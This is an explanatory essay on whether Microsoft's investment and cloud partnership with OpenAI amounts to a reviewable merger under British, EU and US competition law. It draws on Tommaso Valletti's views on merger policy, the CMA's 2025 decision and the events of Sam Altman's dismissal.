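# Tommaso Valletti and the question whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is a merger

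## Valletti, the Microsoft–OpenAI deal and what merger authorities can review

Tommaso Valletti (born 1969) is a professor of economics at Imperial College London. From September 2016 to August 2019 he was chief competition economist of the European Commission, which reviews the largest mergers in the European Union. His field is industrial economics, the study of how firms compete and how weaker competition affects prices and new products. Since leaving the Commission he has sat on the boards of two British financial regulators. Merging companies pay economists well to argue their cases, but Valletti said on a call in May 2023 that he had done no consulting since leaving the Commission. He said he wanted a reputation for having no agenda other than his ideas. The Capitol Forum published the call as *Transcript of Conference Call on Structural Presumption for Merger Review* (2023).

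Valletti holds that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives Microsoft a degree of control that merger authorities should review. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, rented computers to it and took a licence from it, but never bought the company. Whether this arrangement counts as a merger depends on how the law defines control.

### The deal as it stood in November 2023

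OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco. Its stated aim was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone. In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, which develops the GPT models, and Microsoft invested in the subsidiary four months later.

Much of what the public knows about the contracts comes from *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the decision that closed the inquiry into the deal by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which handles merger control in the UK. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA withheld the 2021 figure as a business secret but gave a total of $13 billion for the three rounds, which leaves about $2 billion for 2021. No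 other investor had put in as much.

In return Microsoft received a capped share of profits. Each investor could earn up to a set multiple of its investment, and any profit above that went to the nonprofit. Investors could vote only on matters related to protecting their money. A managing company wholly owned by the nonprofit handled strategy and daily management, so the nonprofit's board had ultimate control. At the start of November 2023 that board had six members, three OpenAI executives and three outsiders. Microsoft had no seat and no right to one. The legal scholars Groza and Oudin, in *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships*, put Microsoft's holding in the for-profit arm at 49%. A holding that size would matter a great deal in an ordinary company, but it gave Microsoft no say in who ran this one.

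The computing contracts gave Microsoft more leverage over OpenAI. Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips wired together in data centres, a capacity the industry calls "compute". Microsoft agreed to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI agreed to buy their capacity. OpenAI had to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for all its other computing, and could host its models and products only there.

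Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, except that OpenAI kept identical rights for itself and held sole rights to certain technology, including anything related to AGI. Both companies could sell products built on the shared technology, within limits, and each owed the other a share of the revenue. OpenAI still decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

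Microsoft's formal rights shrank while its investment grew. Under the 2019 agreements, Microsoft alone was responsible for bringing the new technology to market, and it could appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, though it never did. The 2021 agreements gave OpenAI some freedom to sell independently. The 2023 agreements, which run until 2030, removed the right to appoint a director. By November 2023, just before the board dismissed and then reinstated OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft's investment was thirteen times its original size. Any control it had over OpenAI came from money, compute and the licence, because it had almost no votes.

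### Jurisdiction comes first

Merger control is the power of a competition authority to review, and if necessary block, a deal that joins two businesses. The British and European authorities first establish whether they have jurisdiction, meaning that the deal is of a kind they may review. If they do, they assess whether it harms competition. In Britain, the authority looks for a "substantial lessening of competition" in a UK market.

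Whether a deal is a merger and whether it harms competition are separate questions, but people often confuse them when they argue about Microsoft and OpenAI. Most mergers do no harm, and a deal that worries an authority can still fall outside its merger powers. An authority that decides only the first question has not cleared the deal. The CMA ended its Microsoft case at that point, and wrote that its decision was not a finding "that no competition concerns arise".

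British law calls a deal that the CMA may review a relevant merger situation. The CMA's *Mergers* (2025), the authority's guidance on its own jurisdiction, lists three conditions. Two businesses must "cease to be distinct", which means that they come under common ownership or common control. The deal must be large enough or matter enough in the UK, and any one of these will do:

- the target has a UK turnover above £100 million;
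- the two businesses together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, the deal adds to that share, and one of them has a UK turnover above £10 million;
- one of them has at least a 33% share and a UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection to the UK.

Once a merger is complete and public, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation, though this deadline can sometimes be extended.

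The dispute over OpenAI is about the first of these conditions, and within it about the word "control".

### Three levels of control in Britain

The Enterprise Act 2002 distinguishes three levels, and reaching any one of them can make a deal reviewable.

Material influence, the lowest level of control, is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without determining it. Policy includes the budget, the business plan, senior appointments and major investments. The CMA need not show that the buyer has used its influence, only that it could. Holding more than 25% of the votes is usually enough, since it lets the holder block the special resolutions that British companies often need for big decisions. Below 25% the CMA looks for something more, such as seats on the board, and below 15% it has rarely found material influence.

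Contracts can also give an investor influence. The guidance gives the example of a company that must buy all or most of an important input from its investor, cannot readily get it elsewhere, and could lose it by adopting a policy the investor disliked. In a 2013 case about Eurotunnel, the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that dependence on a supplier is enough only if it gives the supplier a real ability to influence strategic decisions.

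De facto control, the middle level, means determining a company's policy in practice without holding a majority of votes. The clearest example is a shareholder who has over half of the votes actually cast at meetings because other shareholders don't vote. An investor whose expertise carries unusual weight may also qualify. The CMA acknowledges that no "bright line" separates this level from material influence. In the OpenAI decision, it explained that an investor with material influence may be able to veto a policy, while one with de facto control can decide what the policy is.

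The top level, a controlling interest, generally means more than 50% of the votes.

A buyer who moves from one level of control to the next can create a new relevant merger situation each time, so a purchase in stages could give the CMA three chances to review it. If a buyer openly acquired material influence years ago and nobody objected, the four-month limit prevents the CMA from reviewing that step now. The CMA has to show that the buyer has since moved to a higher level.

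Parliament may soon narrow these tests a little. In January 2026 the government proposed replacing the CMA's open-ended list of factors for material influence with a closed one. The law firm Linklaters, in *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, expected the change to have limited effect. The King's Speech of May 2026 included a Competition Reform Bill to make such changes. Norton Rose Fulbright, in *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed*, took a similar view of the bill's effect because the factors that would stay on the list are broad.

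### Decisive influence in the European Union

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), the EC Merger Regulation, the European Commission may review a "concentration", which requires a lasting change of control. The proposal for the Regulation, as given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*, defined control as rights, contracts or any other means that "confer the possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a business. As in Britain, the possibility of influence is enough. The companies' turnover must also be high enough for the Commission to have jurisdiction, as Ashurst's *Quickguide EU merger control* explains.

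Decisive influence is the ability to determine a company's strategic decisions through shares, contract or other means. The EU has no lower threshold, so it cannot review a deal that lets an investor sway a company's decisions but not determine them, even though Britain would treat this as material influence. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* describes decisive influence as the ability to impose strategic decisions or to block them, which makes it different from de facto control. A veto that gives an investor only material influence in Britain may therefore give it decisive influence in the EU.

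A supplier can sometimes have decisive influence over a company through its contracts. Under an older Commission notice, available through the legal database Lexploria, economic dependence may lead to de facto control "in exceptional circumstances", for example where very important long-term supply agreements are combined with structural links such as a shareholding. Groza and Oudin cite the Commission's Sollac/BAMESA decision, in which a shareholder with 30% had control because it also supplied key inputs and had far more economic power over the company than any other shareholder. They add that in past cases of this kind the minority shareholder usually had a significant stake.

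### The American rule

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another*, prohibits acquiring "the whole or any part" of another company's stock or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". It contains no test of control. Unlike a British or European authority, an American one doesn't have to settle the question of control before it considers the effect on competition, but it still has to identify an acquisition of stock or assets.

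American courts have also interpreted "assets" broadly. Groza and Oudin mention a case in which an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, together with a 27.5% commission on the proceeds, counted as an acquisition of assets. They conclude that, for once, American law offers a better basis than European law for challenging such partnerships.

### One investor under each test

Suppose a large cloud company, Harrow, buys 20% of the votes in an AI start-up, Linnet, and supplies all of Linnet's computing. Harrow has no seat on Linnet's board.

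In Britain the 20% would probably not be enough by itself, but turnout could change that. If holders of fewer than 80% of the votes take part in Linnet's meetings, Harrow has more than a quarter of the votes cast and can block special resolutions in practice. The supply contract strengthens the case, especially if chips are scarce and Linnet could not quickly move to another cloud. Together these facts make material influence likely. De facto control is much harder to show. Harrow would need either turnout below 40%, so that it had over half of the votes cast, or evidence that Linnet's dependence lets Harrow decide what Linnet does. The CMA would also have to meet one of the size conditions. If Linnet is small, the third condition is the most promising, provided that Harrow has a third of some UK market.

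The Commission would probably find that it had no case. Harrow's stake is smaller than the 30% in Sollac/BAMESA, and being able to put heavy pressure on a company does not amount to deciding its strategy. The answer could change if the contract gave Harrow a veto over Linnet's strategic decisions, or if Linnet had so few alternatives that it could not in practice refuse Harrow anything.

In the United States, section 7 covers the purchase of the shares, so nobody needs to count votes or measure dependence. The argument would be about harm, such as whether rival cloud companies lose an important customer or Harrow's competitors lose access to Linnet's models. Without the shares, section 7 would less clearly apply, because a contract to supply computing does not obviously transfer any of Linnet's assets to Harrow. An exclusive licence to Linnet's technology might, and Microsoft held such a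 licence from OpenAI.

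## Valletti's argument, premise by premise

Valletti does not appear to have said in public that Microsoft controls OpenAI, or that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic, a rival AI company in which both have invested. Anyone who attributes that view to him is inferring it from his general positions on mergers and large technology firms. The inference is reasonable, though one of his stated views counts against it.

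### What Valletti has said about Microsoft and AI

Valletti's May 2023 call with The Capitol Forum was about mergers in general, and OpenAI never came up. He did discuss Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the video game company Activision, and said that such a price raises a lot of questions. He also defended the CMA for looking ten years ahead, at the danger of one company dominating the cloud.

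Eight weeks later he introduced a webinar on AI and market power for the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists whose competition group he leads. According to the transcript, CEPR's *GEN AI & Market Power* (2023), he complained that people were again saying it was too early to judge, as they had with internet platforms. "We are not 20 years ago, we are 20 years later," he said, adding that market power had emerged in those years. He wanted authorities to weigh the risk of blocking a harmless deal against the risk of allowing a harmful one differently this time.

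Microsoft's deal did come up at the webinar. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, said that it could not possibly raise antitrust concerns because it involved no exclusivity. Andreas Mundt, the president of Germany's competition authority, disagreed. He thought OpenAI's arrival brought no real competition because it was the entry of a tool with a big company behind it. When the chair asked Valletti for his reaction, he did not discuss the deal. He responded to another of Gans's points, that new monopolies would replace today's, which he found worrying as a model of innovation. The contracts described in the CMA's decision show that Gans was wrong about exclusivity, but Valletti did not correct him.

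The word "control" may have added to the confusion. Van Dorpe's *Maverick economist Tommaso Valletti* credits Valletti with warning early about the control that a few technology firms have over much of the economy. That refers to economic power in general, whereas merger law is concerned with one company's control over another.

### Buying instead of building

The case against the deal begins with what the public may lose when a large firm enters a market by buying another company. Economists call a purchase a "killer acquisition" if the buyer shuts down the target's product to protect its own. In May 2020 Gregory Crawford, Valletti and Cristina Caffarra published a column, *How Tech Rolls*, about the reverse killer acquisition, in which the buyer keeps the target's product and drops its own effort to build a competing one. The market then loses the rival product the buyer might have built.

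Suppose Harrow, the imaginary cloud company, plans to launch an AI model in two years that would compete with Linnet's, but then buys Linnet and cancels the project. Linnet's model survives and may even improve, but customers will have one supplier instead of the two they would have had. Market shares on the day of the deal don't reflect this loss, because Harrow's share was zero. To prove harm, an authority has to show that Harrow would have finished its model and that the model would have been good enough to compete.

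Internal documents are often the best evidence. Valletti's favourite example is Facebook, which bought Onavo, an app that tracked what people did on their phones. Its data showed WhatsApp doing much better than Facebook's own Messenger. As Valletti tells it, Mark Zuckerberg concluded that it was better to buy than to make.

The theory applies to Microsoft only if the company would have built its own large models had it not had OpenAI's. Barnett (2026) interprets such partnerships more benignly, as an efficient division of labour. OpenAI was good at developing models, while Microsoft had data centres and business customers. If Microsoft was never going to be a significant model developer, the partnership did not remove a competitor from the market.

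Microsoft's later conduct doesn't fully fit either account. After the CMA closed its case in March 2025, Windows Central's *Microsoft's OpenAI "tech bromance" dodges UK merger probe* reported that Microsoft was building its own models and testing those of the Chinese company DeepSeek in Copilot, its AI assistant, to break away from OpenAI. Microsoft therefore did not permanently give up building models, which weakens the claim that the deal removed a rival. But if it could build models in 2025, it might have done so sooner without OpenAI, and the partnership may have delayed a competitor by several years. Microsoft's plans and budgets from before the 2019 and 2023 investments would be much better evidence than the later models.

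Gans also found it reassuring that Microsoft did not seem to be slowing OpenAI down. That is a good answer to the fear of an ordinary killer acquisition, but it does not address a reverse killer acquisition, in which the buyer's own project disappears while the target can flourish.

### Influence without votes

For the deal to count as a merger, money, computing and contracts must also be able to give an investor the kind of influence that shares normally give. This premise has the least support in Valletti's own words. He does treat dependence as a source of power, and said on the call that people who depend on a handful of firms are "at the will of a few unaccountable and unelected private companies". But he was talking about society as a whole, not about a start-up's dependence on its supplier.

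When companies claim that they must merge to combine their strengths, Valletti asks why an arm's-length contract would not do. He cited Oliver Hart, a Nobel laureate in economics, who argues that companies can now write contracts covering far more eventualities than they once could. In Hart's view, a contract can achieve anything a merger can except make it legal to abuse market power. Microsoft could use this argument in its own defence, since it wanted OpenAI's technology and signed contracts for it without buying the company.

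Valletti's preference for contracts is hard to reconcile with a merger case against Microsoft unless he can distinguish the partnership from the contracts he prefers. His best argument, which he has not made, depends on the phrase "arm's length". It describes a bargain between independent parties, each free to deal with others. OpenAI did not have that freedom in 2023, because it was tied to the cloud of its largest investor.

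At the webinar, Caffarra, his co-author from 2020, asked whether companies were replacing mergers with agreements that merger rules would miss. A year later, in *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, Caffarra (2024) argued that they were. A company can present its stake as purely financial, take a share of profits instead of equity, hire a start-up's staff and leave the company as a shell, or exploit time limits. She summarises Microsoft's defence over OpenAI as the claim that an earlier investment had already given it material influence, so a much larger one changed nothing. She thinks these deals cannot be neutral for competition, because an investor that provides money and cheap computing gets early notice of new features and products.

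Others have supplied evidence of influence. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the partnerships give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others may lack. *Microsoft's "partnership" with OpenAI* (2024), by the British campaign group Foxglove, claims that Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to take back its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* (2025) is more cautious about who was behind such moves, because Microsoft's actions are often hard to separate from those of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. It states as fact that Microsoft later received a non-voting observer's seat on the board.

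The obvious objection is that influence of this kind falls short of what the law requires. *Comments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority on Microsoft's Partnership* (2023), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argued that the deal did not meet the British criteria for a relevant merger situation. Fortune (2024) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the European Commission also thought the deal fell short of a takeover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* largely accepts this reading of the law but sees it as a flaw in the law. It argues that merger control exists to identify control, while power over AI companies increasingly comes through partial stakes, computing agreements and access close to the board.

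### One blocked merger a year

Valletti thinks that authorities have let far too many mergers through. He says the European Commission blocked about one a year over 30 years. He adds that the US Department of Justice litigated about 150 cases a year in the 1990s but only 50 or 60 two decades later, and that the United States blocked no digital mergers for 20 years.

These counts are weak evidence by themselves. Nobody can tell whether one blocked merger a year is too few without knowing how many harmful mergers companies proposed, and companies often change or abandon a deal when they expect trouble. For example, while Valletti was at the Commission, it approved two huge agrochemical mergers, Dow with DuPont and Bayer with Monsanto, on the condition that the companies sell large businesses, so neither appears in a count of blocked deals.

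Valletti also argues from the results of past mergers. Economists advising the authorities predicted that the approved mergers would do no harm, but he says prices rose after every one. That is surely too strong, and he gave no figures for it on the call. His account of particular cases is more persuasive. When Facebook bought Instagram, the reviewers defined the market as online camera apps, counted three or four competitors and approved the deal. They also approved the WhatsApp purchase, because the app had no turnover from which to calculate a market share. Meanwhile, Facebook was boasting to investors that it had 90 to 95% of American advertising on social networks.

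It is harder to say whether authorities can infer from those mistakes what to do about AI. Gans admitted at the webinar that 20 years earlier he would have done a terrible job of predicting which companies would dominate. He preferred to wait, because an authority that acts on a bad forecast may protect the incumbents it wanted to expose to competition. Valletti gave a general answer in an interview with Shaxson in *The European System of Monopoly*, saying that academics can always ask for more research, but policymakers have to choose in finite time and take risks.

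The risk of waiting to intervene depends largely on how hard the deal would be to undo later. Facebook absorbed Instagram, and separating them now would be very hard. Microsoft and OpenAI remained two companies and have rewritten their contracts several times. Fortune (2025) reported that their October 2025 agreement ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights. Waiting was therefore less risky here than in Valletti's examples. The inquiries may have helped loosen the partnership, though. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) described an alleged link between growing scrutiny from the authorities and Microsoft's decision to give up its observer's seat.

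### "Make, don't buy"

Valletti sums up his remedy, a rule for the largest firms, as "make, don't buy". He set it out with Filippo Lancieri in a 2023 policy paper, *Structuring a Structural Presumption for Merger Review*. A structural presumption treats mergers by very large firms as harmful unless the firms prove otherwise. The firms could still grow as much as they liked by developing their own products.

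The proposal grew out of Valletti's disappointment with the agrochemical cases, in which his team tried to show that mergers would reduce innovation as well as raise prices. Consultants and lawyers attacked every measurement, and he came to think that more sophisticated economics would only give them more to attack. The theory of reverse killer acquisitions is open to the same attacks, because an authority has to prove what a buyer would have built. A presumption moves that burden to the buyer. Valletti thinks this is fair because companies know their own plans, and because the Commission has about a thousand competition staff for half a billion citizens.

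He described several kinds of indicator, which authorities could combine:

- **The buyer's size and profits.** These include turnover, stock market value and monthly users, along with margins, the gap between a firm's prices and its costs.
- **The price of the deal.** An authority could subtract the target's tangible assets to see what else the buyer is paying for. If a firm pays $10 billion for a company whose buildings and machines are worth $1 billion, the other $9 billion needs explaining.
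- **Concentration in the industry.** The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a merger of two of them raises it to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. Valletti would calculate it from official industry statistics, because companies are inventive about defining markets in their own favour.

Valletti gave no numerical cut-offs on the call. Once a firm is over the threshold in its core business, the presumption would cover its purchases in any market, even an unrelated one. To rebut it, the firm would have to prove that it needs the deal to achieve something useful and has no alternative. He would make rebuttal easier where the two businesses complement each other strongly or where the target is short of money, and almost impossible for the most dominant firms.

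Critics reply that large technology firms are an important source of competition in AI. The Centre for European Reform's *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* urges authorities to accept that these firms will play a key role and to ensure they compete fiercely with one another. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products, add new functions to existing digital services, so the owners of those services have a strong reason to compete. CCIA, a technology industry association, argues that partnerships help new firms enter the market. A cloud company earns more when many AI developers need computing power, so it has a motive to fund several of them.

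Valletti's rule would still let large firms compete by building their own products. He also doubts that their acquisitions help start-ups much. He says that investors avoid markets close to a dominant firm, citing work by the economist Luigi Zingales and others on this "kill zone", and that a founder with only one possible buyer gets a poor price. This argument is good for ordinary apps but less convincing for companies that train the largest models, because few investors can pay for the computing. If a strict rule had kept Microsoft out, OpenAI would have needed to find $13 billion elsewhere. Martens (2024) warns that if training costs keep growing exponentially, collaboration may have to take precedence over competition, even between the big technology firms.

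### Applying the presumption to Microsoft's $10 billion

Valletti has not applied his presumption to Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI, which MergerLinks' *Microsoft completed a $10bn Investment in OpenAI* (2023) lists among completed deals. The first steps of applying it are fairly clear. On the call he put Microsoft's stock market value at $2 trillion, so the company would pass any sensible test of size. The authority would not have to define a market for AI models or wait for one to mature, because the presumption covers a dominant firm's purchases in any market.

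The $10 billion price, ten times what Facebook paid for Instagram, would also attract attention, but it is harder to interpret than the price of a takeover. The buyer of a whole company pays its previous owners for everything it has, whereas an investment funds what the company will do next. Part of the $10 billion therefore reflects the cost of training and running models, and subtracting OpenAI's tangible assets from it would not give a meaningful figure for what Microsoft was buying.

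Microsoft could then try to rebut the presumption, and it would have two strong arguments. OpenAI needed far more money than it had, and its models and Microsoft's data centres complemented each other. Valletti would relax the rule on either ground. He would presumably still ask why an ordinary contract for computing was not enough, without the share of profits or the exclusive licence. Microsoft could reply that nobody commits $10 billion without expecting a return, but that would explain the share of profits much better than the exclusive licence.

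All of this assumes that Microsoft bought something. The presumption affects how an authority judges a merger, not which deals count as mergers. In Britain and the EU, an authority would still have to establish control first, so shifting the burden of proof on harm would not have let it review Microsoft's profit share. Under the American rule, a lawyer could argue that the profit share or the exclusive licence was itself an acquisition. To cover such deals in Europe, legislators would have to add a rule that treats a large profit share or an exclusive licence as an acquisition in its own right.

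The October 2025 restructuring reduced this difficulty. According to Fortune, Microsoft now has a 27% stake, worth about $135 billion, in OpenAI's new for-profit corporation, and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. The stake is much easier to describe as a purchase than a capped claim on profits was, although the nonprofit foundation still controls the company.

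## Does Microsoft control OpenAI? The British and European answers

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Microsoft had no vote in these decisions. Those five days produced the best evidence both that Microsoft controlled OpenAI (its own conduct) and that it didn't (the board's conduct).

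### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

An investor in control of a company would expect a say in who runs it, but OpenAI's board acted alone. The CMA found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement, and that the board's reasons were unrelated to the partnership.

Microsoft responded within a day. By Saturday evening it had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his team, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. On Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman was joining. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and on Tuesday Microsoft promised a job to anyone who came. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had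 estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion.

Microsoft's executives also vetted candidates for the new board, whom Altman discussed with them by text. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, they objected to some, including Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director whom one of the executives had suggested. Nadella testified that he opposed both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later joined the board. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Larry Summers too risky, but Summers got a seat. Nadella also testified that the board could have ignored his views and that Altman had started the conversation.

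Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff put pressure on the board only because the staff wanted Altman back. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of events. That seems right, because helping to bring Altman back with the staff's support doesn't show that Microsoft could decide what OpenAI does in ordinary times.

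In December 2023 Microsoft obtained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board, which it had pushed for after the dismissal, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it no longer needed it.

### How the CMA reached its decision

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 because of these events. Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence, the lowest level of control under British merger law, since 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even that. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and giving examples of Microsoft using that position. The CMA redacted most of the details in its published decision. OpenAI was renegotiating its computing terms around the time it gave this second account,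 so it had a reason to stress Microsoft's power.

Nobody now disputed the lower level of control, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had moved up to de facto control, meaning the ability to determine OpenAI's commercial policy. It looked at three possible sources of such control.

The first was money and the formal rights that came with it. Microsoft had few such rights, but internal documents showed that it was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence". This influence then weakened. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft itself, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks. The nonprofit's board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent.

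Computing gave Microsoft more influence. OpenAI's demand for it grew rapidly while Microsoft was the only supplier, and the CMA found that controlling this supply let Microsoft exert significant pressure on OpenAI. On 21 January 2025 the companies announced new terms. Microsoft would have a right of first refusal over new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could buy any shortfall elsewhere. OpenAI could also build capacity with others for research and training, which allowed for Stargate, a data-centre venture with an initial budget of $100 billion. But OpenAI still had to run its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, exclusively on Microsoft's cloud. Even after these changes, the CMA thought Microsoft could use computing to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

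The third source was intellectual property and Microsoft's rights over how OpenAI sold its technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Apple's proposal to put ChatGPT features into its devices did go ahead, apparently because Microsoft was content with it. In August 2023 OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which, as Microsoft pointed out, directly targeted Microsoft's business customers.

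On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's policy but did not control it. It published the full text on 15 April. The strongest evidence against control was that OpenAI had found new investors, obtained computing power elsewhere and made deals with third parties when doing so did not suit Microsoft.

The CMA gave particular weight to the January 2025 terms, which were only six weeks old, and its decision concerns the partnership "in its current form". It therefore did not say whether Microsoft had de facto control in November 2023, when OpenAI depended on Microsoft for all its computing and most of its money. A decision in the summer of 2024 would have come before the new cloud terms, the October funding round and Stargate. The CMA might have reached the same conclusion then, but the case for control would have been considerably stronger.

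### Too early in 2019, too late in 2023

The CMA could not instead review the material influence that Microsoft admitted, because the four-month limit for doing so had passed years before. In 2019 its staff had seen no reason to investigate, since AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI, which included a $10 billion investment. The CMA again declined to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new agreements did not change that.

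This history fits Caffarra's complaint about deals that exploit time limits. The CMA describes material influence as a spectrum that runs from a low level to just short of control. An investor can start at the low end with a small deal that nobody cares about, wait four months, and then move almost to the high end without creating anything new for the CMA to review. Microsoft's investment rose from $1 billion to $13 billion while its influence stayed within that spectrum.

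Without a time limit, an investor could never be sure that a completed deal was safe, and people might be less willing to fund young companies. The limit was also one of several obstacles. A company with no British sales could not have met the turnover condition in 2019, and the condition based on the buyer's own 33% market share did not exist until January 2025. A longer deadline would therefore have helped less than a rule that treats a very large new investment as a fresh event, even when the investor's level of control stays the same.

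Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, faced much the same problem. It can review some investments that give influence without control, and in November 2023 it concluded that Microsoft's 2019 investment had probably given the company such influence. But OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the time, so the deal fell outside German merger control. The authority said it might look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

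### The Commission closes one chapter

In January 2024 the European Commission said it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under its merger rules, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU looking at Microsoft's OpenAI investment* (2024) reported. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in a speech that June that the question was whether Microsoft had acquired control "on a lasting basis", and that the Commission had concluded it had not. "So we are closing this chapter, but the story is not over," she added, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*.

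The Commission published no reasoned decision like the CMA's, so outsiders cannot tell how it weighed the evidence. The phrase "on a lasting basis" suggests that it might have seen Microsoft's influence during the board crisis as temporary. In the EU, a power to block senior appointments can amount to decisive influence, and Microsoft's executives successfully objected to some candidates. But they did so in one text conversation, at Altman's invitation, and Microsoft had no right to object again.

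Vestager then turned to ordinary antitrust rules, which cover restrictive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position. These rules don't require the Commission to show that one company controls another. ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reported that the Commission had sent questions about the companies' agreement to find out whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors. Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024) reported that the Commission would also question Microsoft's rivals. No formal case appears to have followed, and the companies have since removed most of the exclusivity themselves.

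In the United States, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft over the same exclusivity, arguing that the company had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

### Political pressure and a narrower British test

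Rosa Curling, co-executive director of Foxglove, called the British decision a sign that large technology firms had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The government had been pressing regulators to support economic growth. In January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business.

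The timing is suggestive, but it fits the CMA's own explanation just as well, because Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new cloud terms in the same week that the chair left. Critics also pointed out that the decision came one day after the inquiry formally opened. This is much weaker evidence, because the CMA had first asked for comments 15 months earlier, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), and its decision drew on internal documents from both companies. The executive director for mergers, Joel Bamford, signed it, not the chair. Still, the test has no clear line between its levels and leaves a lot to judgement, so political pressure could have affected the decision, though nobody has produced direct evidence that it did.

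Bamford stressed that the ruling was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*. The CMA had initially been concerned that Microsoft might restrict rival cloud and software companies' access to OpenAI's models, that rival suppliers of AI computing might lose a very important customer, and that the two companies both developed models and chatbots. It reached no conclusion on any of these concerns.

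The government has since moved to limit what the CMA can review. Its January 2026 consultation, which ended on 31 March, proposed a closed list of factors that would cover de facto control as well as material influence, according to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*. Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* adds that ministers would keep some power to amend the thresholds later. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in its *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, called the closed lists "directionally correct" but said they did not go far enough.

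The Competition Reform Bill is meant to put these changes into law. For AI partnerships, the important detail is whether the final list includes dependence on a supplier. If it does, the CMA could still reason about computing as it did with OpenAI. Otherwise, it might be unable to review a deal that gives an investor few votes but an exclusive cloud contract. Neither version would solve the problem of deals built in stages, because a closed list limits the evidence of influence but doesn't change the levels of control.

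### The contracts after the decision

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their terms twice since the CMA closed its case. The table compares the January 2025 terms with those announced in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft has first refusal | No first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
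| Sales through other clouds | API on Azure only | API still on Azure only, except for US national security customers | All products on any cloud, though they normally launch first on Azure |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, except for AGI | Exclusive until AGI; access to models and products until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
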